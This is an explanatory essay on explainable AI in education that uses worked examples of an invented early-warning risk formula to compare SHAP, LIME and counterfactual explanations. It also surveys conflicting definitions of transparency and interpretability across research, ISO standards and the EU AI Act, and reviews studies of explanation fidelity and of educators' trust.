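# Why explainable AI in education has no common framework, vocabulary or accountability standard

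## Explainable AI and the decisions it is asked to explain in education

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and systems meant to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. It began as a concern of engineers. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report for a European Commission initiative on digital education, describes developers who wanted explanations mainly to check that their own models were reliable. People who deal with schools, universities and exam bodies have different questions. A student may want to know why an essay got a low mark, a teacher why an alert has appeared next to a student's name, and a ministry whether the system it paid for treats rural pupils fairly. Researchers and lawmakers have used the same few terms to address all these questions (transparency, interpretability, explainability, understandability), but they define them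 in competing ways.

### The systems

Software that predicts student failure already runs at national scale. It uses data that schools record anyway, such as attendance and test scores, to estimate each student's chance of failing a course or dropping out. UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* (2026) describes a national early warning system that the agency developed with Malaysia's education ministry. Wadhwani AI says the system it built for the state government of Gujarat, India, covers more than 50,000 schools. Moroccan researchers, some of them at the education ministry, present a similar model in *AI-based identification and support of at-risk students* (2025) and use Shapley values to divide each prediction among the model's inputs.

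Such a system can classify most students correctly even though most of the students it flags will pass. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, imagine one tested on 1,000 students, of whom 50 go on to fail. It classifies 93% of the students correctly, but only 30 of the 80 students it flags fail, and it misses another 20 who do. A teacher who receives an alert therefore has good reason to ask what it is based on.

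Automated graders score essays and exam answers. *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, processes the text and the developers align its output to a marking rubric. Tutoring software keeps a running estimate of what a student knows, called the "learner model", and uses it to recommend the next exercise and determine when the student has practised a skill enough. Admissions software sorts applications, which saves staff time and, its advocates hope, avoids human prejudice. Kieser and colleagues note the objection that biased data or algorithms can spread existing prejudice to every applicant at once.

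Exam-monitoring software tracks candidates through a webcam or a log of their computer activity and flags possible cheating. A plagiarism checker can show the student's passage next to the matching source and let the instructor judge. A suspicion score for eye movements is harder to check, because a recording shows what the candidate did but not why the software counted it as suspicious.

### Who wants reasons, and what for

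According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an explanation might help the person affected by a decision understand it, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a better result next time. A student may want all three, but one text rarely provides them all. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck composed a sample message telling a learner that their essay scored 85 out of 100, that evidence earned only 10 of its 20 points, and that two more references would raise that part of the score. A student can use this to improve the next essay, but it is almost no use for an appeal because it doesn't let the student check whether the grader weighed the evidence properly.

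Teachers need explanations to decide whether to act on an output. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*, Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022) add that educators must then account for themselves to students, parents and government. In the teacher's version of Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck's sample, language and expression account for 47% of the variation in a class's grades, although the rubric gives them a weight of 30%. This gap is a reason to reread the borderline essays, and no student could discover it from a single mark. Parents, according to Bellas and colleagues, want to follow their child's progress so that they can help.

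An institution deciding whether to buy a system, keep it, or add more human markers needs figures on how the system performs as a whole. In the same invented scenario, the grader agrees with human markers on 91% of essays overall but on only 74% in philosophy. Regulators and policymakers want to know whether a system treats groups of students differently, and individual explanations are poor evidence of that, even in large numbers. Even Wachter and colleagues, who want everyone to receive an individual explanation, think large-scale statistical analysis is better for uncovering systematic bias.

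### Why people can read a rule but not a network

Tutoring software shows the difference because developers have built it both ways. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes programs that taught geometry and the programming language LISP using production rules, which pair a situation with a step to take. In one geometry rule, the situation is having to prove that two triangles are congruent, and the step is to try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The developers also wrote rules for typical mistakes. The program compares each step the student takes with its rules. If the step fits a correct solution, the program does not interrupt, and if it fits a known mistake, the program displays a message generated from the faulty rule. In one exercise, a student starts a counter at 1, and the program responds that the starting value has to change each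 time someone runs the function.

When a rule-based programming tutor shows a student a message, anyone who asks why can look up the rule that produced it, and that rule is already a statement about programming. But *DeepTutor* (2026), a paper on tutoring with language models, notes that such rules took a lot of manual work for each new subject.

Some statistical models are nearly as easy to follow. In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) describe Bayesian knowledge tracing, which needs four numbers for each skill: the chance that the student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of a lucky guess and the chance of a slip. Suppose the estimated probability that a student has mastered fractions is 0.40, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1. A teacher can check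 with a calculator that a correct answer raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, before any allowance for learning.

Deep knowledge tracing does the same job with a neural network. The student's record of right and wrong answers goes in as ones and zeros. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a nonlinear function and repeats the process until it produces predicted chances of success. According to Khalid and colleagues, the list of numbers it computes in between has no intuitive interpretation. A developer can print out every weight, but no single weight describes fractions or the student, and each one matters only in combination with the rest. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs had 941 weights.

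Simpler models can also grow too large to understand. Khosravi and colleagues warn that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, becomes incomprehensible once it has enough complicated branches.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A developer who has to give reasons for a model's decisions can build a model that people can read, or build an opaque one and add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards (post-hoc explanation). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models and that explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) records her proposal that anyone who wants to use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects someone's life should first have to prove that no readable model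 has similar accuracy.

The case for a readable model then depends on how much accuracy it loses. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such models often predict less well, though it warns that post-hoc explanations may not match what the opaque model computed. The loss looks real in essay grading. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck point out that a grader has to recognize argument and coherence, and that simple models tend to do this worse than transformers.

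The case for a neural network is much weaker when the data are a short record of right and wrong answers. Khalid and colleagues trained a neural network and two readable models on 500 simulated students. Performance factors analysis, a readable model that counts past successes and failures on each skill, predicted 81% of test answers correctly, against 72% for the neural network and 70% for Bayesian knowledge tracing, the other readable model. When the models chose the exercises, students reached mastery after about 6 tasks with either readable model and after a median of 14 with the network. However, the students were simulated, there were four tasks to choose from, and the difference nearly disappeared when the choices were made by 12 human teachers who could see the models' estimates. On this limited evidence, Rudin's test would probably exclude many neural networks that predict failure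 from a few columns of numbers, but hardly any that grade essays.

Practice has been moving away from her position. In 2022 Khosravi and colleagues found that most of the educational examples they reviewed used readable models. *DeepTutor* describes a shift towards tutors built on large language models, often with less emphasis on a learner model that anyone can inspect. A language model can write fluent reasons for its own grade, but the same network generates those reasons.

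Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as one student's grade, while a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. A student with a complaint needs a local explanation, and a head teacher choosing software needs a global one. Neither can replace the other because, as Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck observe, a system can be fair in aggregate and still treat a particular learner unfairly. A common way to explain an opaque model globally is to train a readable model to imitate it. Khosravi and colleagues advise caution because the imitation may match the original closely for some students and diverge widely for others.

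### One student's risk score, explained three ways

The following early warning model is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It calculates the log-odds of failing a course:

log-odds = −1.0 + 0.30 × missed assignments − 0.04 × (quiz average − 60) + 0.5 if the student enrolled late

Log-odds are a scale on which separate influences add up. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half, and the formula for the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Our student has missed five assignments, averages 50 on quizzes and enrolled late. The student's log-odds are −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4, a probability of about 0.80, and the school's dashboard shows a warning.

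The formula can serve as the explanation for a model like this. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The formula is a global explanation because each missed assignment adds 0.30 for every student, and it becomes a local one when filled in with one student's record. It also lets people see and dispute the weights. Late enrolment counts as much as one and two-thirds missed assignments, and a student who enrolled late because their family moved in October might well object.

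Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output, measured against a point of comparison. That point could be an average student with two missed assignments, a quiz average of 65 and enrolment on time, whose log-odds are −0.6 (a probability of about 0.35). In a linear model, each input's share is its weight times the difference in that input between the student being explained and the average student.

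| Input | This student | Average student | Share of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed assignments | 5 | 2 | 0.30 × 3 = +0.9 |
| Quiz average | 50 | 65 | −0.04 × (−15) = +0.6 |
| Late enrolment | yes | no | +0.5 |

The shares add up to 2.0, the distance from −0.6 to 1.4. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, gives these shares for a linear model if the inputs vary independently, which missed work and quiz scores hardly do.

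Other models take more work to explain. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the student's inputs one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. Because that movement can depend on which inputs have already been revealed, SHAP averages over every possible order. Order matters in the invented model when its output is a probability. Revealing the missed assignments first raises the average student's risk by 22 points, from 35% to 57%, while revealing them last raises it by 18 points, from 62% to 80%. The average over all six orders is about 20 points for missed assignments, 13 for quizzes and 11 for late enrolment. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so in practice the software estimates these averages.

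Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when its effect on the model grows. The proof leaves open which student to use as the comparison. If our student is compared with one who has four missed assignments, a quiz average of 70 and enrolment on time, the shares become +0.3, +0.8 and +0.5, and poor quiz scores are now the main reason.

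*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that estimates attributions by experiment. To explain an essay's grade, LIME makes many copies of the essay with random words removed and runs each through the grader. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. This model uses only a handful of words, and their weights are the explanation.

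LIME's explanations are meant to be accurate only for cases similar to the one being explained. One more missed assignment adds about 4 percentage points of risk for our student but about 7 for the average student, so an explanation that is correct for one would mislead the other. LIME can also reveal when a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. An essay grader could likewise give accurate scores based on words that have nothing to do with the quality of the essay.

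A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed, choose a target output and search for the smallest change to the record that reaches it, measuring each change relative to how much that input usually varies. If our target is a risk below 0.5, the student would have reached it with no missed assignments (log-odds −0.1, a probability of 0.48), with a quiz average above 85, or with two missed assignments and a quiz average of 65. Enrolling on time would have lowered the risk only to 0.71.

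The student is told about whichever of these changes counts as smaller, which depends on how much students typically differ on each measure. If they typically differ by two assignments and ten quiz points, the five assignments are the smaller change, but if the typical difference in assignments is only one, the change in quiz scores is smaller.

A counterfactual reveals nothing about the model's weights to the student, which is part of its appeal for a company with trade secrets. It can still reveal what a prediction depends on. In Wachter and colleagues' data, the closest counterfactual that gave one law student an average predicted grade changed the student's entrance score from 28 to 33.5 and their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part. *KTCF*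 (2026) adapts counterfactuals to tutoring, for students, teachers, families and caregivers. It looks for the earlier wrong answers that would have had to be right for the model to predict mastery of a skill.

A counterfactual, though, describes only what would change the model's output. Handing in five assignments would lower our student's risk score, but it might not teach the student enough to pass the course, and the deadlines may be over by the time the warning appears.

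The school has the student's record and the warning. The company that built the system may be the only one with the formula, and a teacher may have to decide what happens next without having seen the formula or the shares. Which of these explanations, if any, is the student entitled to, and from whom?

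## What transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability mean

If the school's contract with the company requires the early warning system to be "transparent", the company could publish its formula, hand out a leaflet about the data behind the model, or print a one-sentence explanation beside each warning. It could find a published definition to support any of these. Similarly, a student who asks for an explanation may get something quite different from what they wanted.

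### Fifteen definitions of explainable AI

Education researchers do not agree on what XAI is. In *Systematic Literature Review*, Altukhi and Pradhan (2025) collected 15 definitions of it from 19 studies, along with 62 challenges that the studies raise about using it in education. They searched IEEE, Scopus and ACM for English-language journal articles and conference papers published between January 2020 and August 2023, following PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. A script selected titles containing words such as "Explainable" or "XAI", and they then read abstracts and full texts to choose the 19 studies.

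Their selection figures contain an error. They found 2,690 studies and removed 2,473 by title, which leaves 217, but they report 236 remaining abstracts. The 236 is probably a slip, because they then excluded 189 and arrived at 28, which is correct only if they started from 217. The error doesn't affect the final 19 studies. *Integrating Explainable AI in Education* (Altukhi and Pradhan, 2026) extended the work to 35 articles and 95 challenges, but its abstract gives only these final numbers and so doesn't correct the 236.

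The title filter is a bigger problem for a review of terminology. A paper about "interpretable" or "transparent" models could drop out before anyone read its abstract. Khalid and colleagues' later comparison of knowledge-tracing models, which has "Interpretability" in its title and neither of the script's two words, is the sort of paper it would tend to miss. (The filter must have been fairly loose, since one of the 15 definitions comes from a paper on "Internet of Behaviour" models with neither word in its title.) The sample therefore leans towards people who already call their work XAI, and even they define it in six ways:

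| What XAI is | Definitions | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, techniques or tools | 7 | "tools and techniques" that make a model's decision-making more transparent |
| An ability of a system | 2 | "the ability of machines to explain their decisions and actions" |
| A type of system | 2 | AI "designed to be more transparent and understandable" |
| A way of developing systems | 2 | "an approach to developing AI models" that people can easily understand |
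| A field of research | 1 | research on models that can explain their predictions |
| A movement | 1 | "a movement, initiatives, and actions" on transparency and trust |

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Some definitions describe XAI as a method for explaining a system's outputs, and others as the system's ability to explain them. These are compatible, because adding the method gives the system the ability. Several definitions are also near-copies. Three describe, in almost the same words, methods and techniques that let "human experts" understand the results. Another two describe techniques for making a model's decision-making transparent and interpretable, and two more describe a system's ability to explain its decisions. Counting each set of near-copies once leaves 11 definitions, so the figure of 15 overstates the disagreement.

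The remaining disagreement is about who has to understand. A dashboard that specialists can read but parents can't would satisfy the three definitions that mention human experts. Others require that humans in general understand. Only one of the 15 definitions mentions students, and it describes a single application, in which software identifies the factors that affect a student's learning and derives rules to predict the results.

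Altukhi and Pradhan sorted the 62 challenges into seven groups: explainability (23), ethics (20), technical matters (19, though they also give 17), human-computer interaction (17), trustworthiness (13), policy and guidelines (9) and other (4). These add up to 105 because one challenge can belong to several groups. For example, the complaint that there are no standardized methods for explainability counts under both explainability and policy.

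The review assigns challenges to groups by keyword, and "transparency" is a keyword for explainability, ethics and trustworthiness. Its conclusion that these themes overlap is therefore partly a product of its own keyword lists. "Strategies" is a keyword for policy, which seems to be why the difficulty of preventing students from dropping out is in that group, although it has little to do with explaining AI. The review is decent evidence that researchers use the vocabulary loosely, but weak evidence about which problems matter most, because a group's total depends on how broad its keywords are.

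### Four words and their other meanings

Bellas and colleagues offer schools four definitions chosen from existing research. Transparency means that those concerned can find out what data and model a system uses, how the developers built and tested it, how reliable its results are, and what it is for. Interpretability is how far a person can follow how the model itself reaches its output. Explainability means that the system, or a tool added to it, gives reasons for an output. Understandability is how far the person receiving an explanation can make sense of it.

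Some researchers call interpretability passive and explainability active. A simple early warning formula is easy to follow as it stands, while a neural network needs a tool such as SHAP to produce reasons. Understandability also depends on the reader, even when the software stays the same. A table showing each factor's contribution in log-odds may be clear to a school's data analyst but useless to a twelve-year-old.

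Some of the research definitions that Bellas and colleagues quote include more than this. In one, transparent information "enhances the understanding" of those who receive it, which makes transparency depend on understandability. In another, the purpose of explainability is to build trust that the AI's decisions are correct and unbiased. That purpose can't be part of the definition, because a useful explanation sometimes should reduce trust, such as when it shows a student that an essay grader marked them down for their dialect.

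Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck define the four words in nearly the same way as the report by Bellas and colleagues, but they also co-wrote that report, so the agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Other work defines the words differently. In *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, Issa and Romeike treat explainability as one practical dimension of transparency. They define understandability as the user's ability to form an accurate mental model of the system with the help of explanations designed for teaching.

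| Word | Meaning in Bellas and colleagues | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information about the system is available | The model is readable in itself (Altukhi and Pradhan) |
| Interpretability | A person can follow how the model works | The ability to explain a system's results (Altukhi and Pradhan) |
| Explainability | The system or an added tool gives reasons for an output | A heading that includes the other three words (Altukhi and Pradhan) |
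| Understandability | The recipient can make sense of the explanation | The user has an accurate picture of the system (Issa and Romeike) |

Altukhi and Pradhan took their definitions from other researchers, so they are not the only ones to use the words this way. They use "transparency" for what Bellas and colleagues call "interpretability", and "interpretability" for something close to what Bellas and colleagues call "explainability". Two people could therefore agree that a grading system must be "interpretable" while one expects a simple model and the other expects a paragraph of feedback.

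Other papers use understandability and interpretability as synonyms. Bellas and colleagues trace this to technical papers in which the user is the developer. When only the developer reads an explanation, following the model and making sense of the explanation are nearly the same in practice. In a school, the reader is rarely the developer, so the two ideas need separate words.

### The vocabulary of standards bodies and the AI Act

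The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint general glossary for AI, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). It defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This is close to the meaning in Bellas and colleagues, but "appropriate" lets a company keep some information secret. The glossary defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) also uses this definition.

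ISO/IEC's more specialized *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, or TS 6254, followed in September 2025. The March 2025 draft acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and chooses explainability as the umbrella term, defining it as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods include both ways of letting people interpret a model directly and ways of producing explanations. The term therefore covers interpretability and explainability as Bellas and colleagues define them, along with much of understandability. The definition also makes it necessary to specify the audience, which the 2022 wording left open.

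AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records that some of the people consulted on the early drafts, who came from companies, government, civil society and universities, wanted two definitions of explainability. The policy definition was the ability to give people useful explanatory information beyond the results, which could include documents about development or even basic training in algorithms. The algorithmic definition was a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". A vendor might satisfy the policy definition by training teachers well, even if its system gave no reasons for its results.

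*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) lists the kinds of information that people might need about a system. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) has entries for a system's intended purposes, limitations, inputs and outputs, and for how its model processes data. It provides common headings for disclosure but does not prescribe steps to follow. A school and a vendor who both used it would mean the same thing by "limitations", but they could still disagree about how much the vendor should disclose under that heading.

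The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its explanations should be meaningful to their audience, the explanations should accurately reflect how the system arrived at the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The second principle is roughly understandability, and the third is fidelity, which has no separate term in Bellas and colleagues' set of four.

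The EU AI Act gives transparency a much wider meaning in recital 27, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose. Developers and users should handle AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", people should know when they are dealing with AI, deployers should know what a system can and cannot do, and affected persons should know their rights. This meaning differs from Bellas and colleagues' research definition, which they present as equivalent, because a company could publish everything about its data, model and assumptions without telling any student about their rights. The recital also makes explainability part of transparency, whereas some of the research that Altukhi and Pradhan draw on makes transparency part of explainability.

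Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven such documents, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and a framework from the OECD. They assessed each document against 24 questions, such as whether it links transparency to training data or names regulators as an audience. At least two of the researchers rated each document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each question, and a larger group settled disputes. No two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency, but they overlap considerably. Six of the seven include explaining outputs as part of transparency, and the exception, IEEE 7000, is a standard for system design in general. All seven state that information should suit its audience.

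The definitions differ over who the audience is. All of them include end users, but Genovesi and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 22989 does not name people who are affected by a system without using it. In education, these people are often students. For example, a teacher looks at an early warning dashboard, and the student, who may never see it, is called in for a talk. The later draft of TS 6254 partly fixes this by listing "AI subject" among the stakeholders whose objectives matter.

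Education researchers have made little use of these standards. Bellas and colleagues took their definitions from research papers and the AI Act, and so did Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck. Altukhi and Pradhan cite no ISO standard, and although the NIST report is about explanation, they use it only for a list of features that make AI trustworthy. Issa and Romeike are a partial exception because they draw on Germany's standardization roadmap for AI. Four works are a small sample, and TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792 appeared only in autumn 2025, which explains some of the neglect. But ISO/IEC 22989 has been available since 2022. Price may also play a part, since ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254 and 181 for ISO/IEC 12792, while most of the research papers are free to download.

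### Three hard cases

If the school publishes the early warning formula on its website, it has been transparent about the model, in Bellas and colleagues' terms. The model is interpretable to anyone who knows what log-odds are, which excludes most parents. If the formula is the only explanation, its understandability for those parents is close to zero. Under the draft of TS 6254, the system is explainable to a statistician but not to those parents.

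The participants in the AI Standards Hub workshop would probably not call the school transparent, because their definition requires information to be meaningful and understandable. They noted that some other definitions accept full disclosure even when the information is neither. One good reason to prefer those definitions is that a school could otherwise refuse to publish the formula because parents wouldn't understand it, which would also keep it from a maths teacher or journalist who could check it for them. It is more useful to record separately that the formula is public and that parents can't understand it, because secrecy and lack of understanding have different remedies.

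Now suppose the company uses the same formula but keeps it secret. The model is as interpretable as before, but it is no longer transparent to the school, which can't see how it works. Altukhi and Pradhan use "transparency" to mean that a model is readable in itself, so by their definition the secret formula would still count as transparent.

People often call both a secret formula and a neural network a "black box". The draft ISO/IEC TS 6254 separates the two meanings. It defines a closed box as a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box as one whose model is not intelligible in itself, for example because it has millions of parameters. A secret formula is therefore closed but not opaque, while an essay grader built on a neural network with published weights is opaque even though outsiders can inspect the model.

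A school that complains about a black box needs to know whether the box is closed or opaque. A contract clause or perhaps a court order can open a closed box, but disclosure won't make an opaque one readable. If a closed box contains a simple model, outsiders may be able to work it out without disclosure. The early warning formula has only four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights. Someone who knew its form could calculate all four from the exact risk scores of four suitably different students.

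In the last case, the explanation is clear but wrong. Suppose a student has missed three assignments, averages 60 on quizzes and enrolled late. The formula gives log-odds of 0.4, a risk of about 0.60. Compared with the average student from before (two missed assignments, a quiz average of 65, enrolment on time), the missed work adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the quizzes 0.2 and late enrolment 0.5. With enrolment on time, the risk would have been 0.48. But the dashboard displays the three missed assignments as the reason for the warning, even though late enrolment contributed more.

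The system has given a reason that a parent can easily understand, so the message does well on explainability and understandability as Bellas and colleagues define them. But it leaves out the largest influence on the score, and none of their four terms covers that omission. Describing it requires a fifth term, fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. The workshop's definition for algorithms includes fidelity through the word "correctly".

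Issa and Romeike would say that the parent has not understood the system, because the parent's picture of it is inaccurate. Their definition is more demanding and harder to apply. When they tried their teaching materials in a university course, with 18 students in the study, the survey results they reported were about attitudes, such as fear of privacy violations and willingness to use AI. A student could have answered all of those questions favourably with a completely false idea of how the software worked.

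The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system relied on it. The draft counts a clear statement of either as an explanation. If a language model gives an essay 85 and adds that the thesis is clear and the sources are well chosen, those reasons may justify an 85 even if they didn't affect the score. They could satisfy a student who wants to know whether the grade was deserved, but a student who suspects that the model penalized their dialect needs the rationale.

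The draft also uses the term behavioural accuracy for how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is weaker than fidelity. Suppose the system flags only the students who enrolled late, and in one year group they happen to be the same students who missed three or more assignments. The rule "three missed assignments trigger a warning" would match every decision the system made that year, but parents would wrongly believe that missed assignments, rather than late enrolment, had counted most against their children.

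## How to tell whether an explanation is good

If a dashboard lists missed assignments as the main reason for a warning that was based more on late enrolment, parents get a clear but wrong explanation. Asking them whether they understood it would not reveal the mistake. Education researchers have rarely looked for mistakes of this kind. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), Pinto and Paquette reported that Alamri and Alharbi's 2021 review of explainable models for predicting student performance found no study that had evaluated its own explanations.

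Such an evaluation could test four properties, and an explanation can have one of them without the others.

| Property | Question | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the explanation match what the model computed? | Remove the inputs it ranks highest and see whether predictions get worse |
| Stability | Do repeated runs give the same explanation? | Compare the order in which each run ranks the inputs |
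| Comprehension | Can a reader use it to work out what the model does? | Ask the reader to predict the model's next output |
| Effect | Do people decide better or learn more with it? | Compare them with people who see only the output |

### Fidelity to the model

A neural network has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. One removes or alters the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, which should make the predictions worse if those inputs matter. The other uses artificial data in which the researchers know what separates the classes, and checks whether the explanation identifies it. Either approach can mislead, because a record with its quiz average deleted may resemble no real student, and a model can do well on artificial data by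 using something the data's creators did not intend. The two approaches sometimes disagree about the same explanation.

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, ran the removal test on records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. The larger of their two datasets has about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students. Their model combines several hundred decision trees and predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly from 13 inputs, such as past accuracy on the skill and the difficulty of the problem. They ranked the inputs with a version of SHAP made for trees, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and tested it on students who were not in the training data. Retraining avoids the problem of unrealistic records because the new model does not use the removed inputs.

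Removing the top-ranked inputs reduced the model's performance more than removing inputs at random. But two simpler rankings did about as well as SHAP. One adds up how much each input helps the trees separate right answers from wrong ones, and the other shuffles an input's values and measures how much performance drops. The test therefore supports using a sensible ranking but gives no reason to prefer SHAP.

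The removal test also exposed a bug. An early version of one input, the difficulty of the skill, leaked the correct answer during training. The model memorized the leak, and SHAP gave that input 36% of the total importance. On new students, the model's AUC (the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing) dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. The explanation failed the removal test until Padi and colleagues repaired the input. They count this as a success for the test, and it did find a serious fault. However, SHAP was probably right that the model relied on the leaked input. The explanation still failed a test of its accuracy, because removing that input would have improved the retrained model. The test identifies which inputs carry useful information, and a faulty model may be using others.

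An explanation can also be faithful to a model and still mislead teachers about learning if the model was trained on faulty data. In the older dataset, an answer involving several skills appeared once for each skill, so an input meant to summarize a student's recent accuracy could include the answer the model had to predict. Removing more than 170,000 duplicates lowered the model's AUC and changed how the inputs ranked.

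These rankings are also global, so they don't show that the reason given for one student's prediction is right. Padi and colleagues describe their student-level examples as illustrations only.

### Stability, and explainers that disagree

LIME explains an essay's grade by testing randomly altered copies, so two runs on the same essay can highlight different words. A student who reloads the page and gets a different explanation has grounds to doubt both. By contrast, Padi and colleagues' rankings of 13 inputs hardly changed across 15 training runs on overlapping selections of students, with rank correlations of 0.989 or more (1 means an identical order).

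A stable explanation can still be wrong, as it would be if a dashboard printed "missed assignments" next to every warning, including warnings with other causes. Faithful explanations can also differ between very similar students. If a school flags everyone with three or more absences, a student with two absences and a student with three are nearly identical, but the true explanations of their results differ because only the second is flagged.

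Explanations of the early warning formula also vary with the student used for comparison. Compared with the average student, our student was flagged mainly because of missed assignments, which contributed +0.9 against +0.6 for quizzes. Compared with someone who had missed four assignments, averaged 70 on quizzes and enrolled on time, the same student was flagged mainly because of quizzes, which contributed +0.8 against +0.3 for missed assignments. Late enrolment contributed +0.5 both times. Both explanations describe the formula exactly, so both would pass any test of fidelity. A teacher who saw the first would probably chase the missing work, while one who saw the second would probably offer help with the quiz material. The dashboard needs to state the comparison, because "the main reason" has no definite meaning without it.

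Different methods can disagree for the same sort of reason. The three results below are all correct, but each measures something different. If a method reports how much one more unit of each input adds, late enrolment comes first at 0.5, ahead of an assignment at 0.30 and a quiz point at 0.04. When each input's share is measured against the average student, late enrolment comes last. A counterfactual that changes only one input leaves it out, because enrolling on time would still have left the risk at 0.71.

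Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, measured how much explanation methods disagree on real courses. They trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses run by EPFL, a Swiss university. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as how long a student waited before watching a lecture. They then explained the predictions for 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed, using five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two counterfactual methods (CEM and DiCE). To compare the methods, they converted each one's output into importance scores between 0 and 1.

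In a course on digital signal processing, LIME gave importance only to behaviour in the second half, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. Across all five courses, the scores clustered by explainer rather than by course. The choice of explainer therefore affected what seemed to matter for success more than the subject, the students or the model did. Random noise is unlikely to be the cause of these differences, because the two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should. Part of the disagreement comes from how the explainers are designed, though, since LIME picks out only a few inputs while SHAP spreads importance widely.

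To find out which explainer was right, Swamy and colleagues used the instructor's map of which weeks build on which. Week 5 of the signal processing course relies on weeks 3 and 4, and LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some weight to behaviour in week 4 when explaining predictions for week 5. Week 9 relies on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME did not show this connection, and SHAP and CEM showed it weakly. This comparison tests whether an explanation fits the curriculum. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not have used the prerequisite weeks at all, in which case the explainer that left them out described the network more faithfully.

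Padi and colleagues later found that two ways of calculating SHAP values ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. This looks more reassuring, but it doesn't show that LIME and SHAP would now agree about a neural network. The study compared only forms of SHAP, on a tree-based model with 13 inputs.

### Which explanation educators trust

If methods disagree, a school might ask experienced teachers to pick the best explanation. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Trusting the Explainers*, after comparing LIME and SHAP on nine courses, where the two again selected very different inputs. They interviewed 26 university educators, five of them in a pilot. The other 21 each saw three explanations for each of two courses and chose the one they trusted most. One came from LIME, one came from SHAP, and the researchers had corrupted the third by turning signs of success into signs of failure.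 The educators did not know which was which, or that one was wrong.

Their percentages correspond to these numbers of educators:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with online lectures before class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, fully online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, fully online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators picked the corrupted explanation in 12 of their 42 choices, compared with the 14 expected from random guessing. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses.

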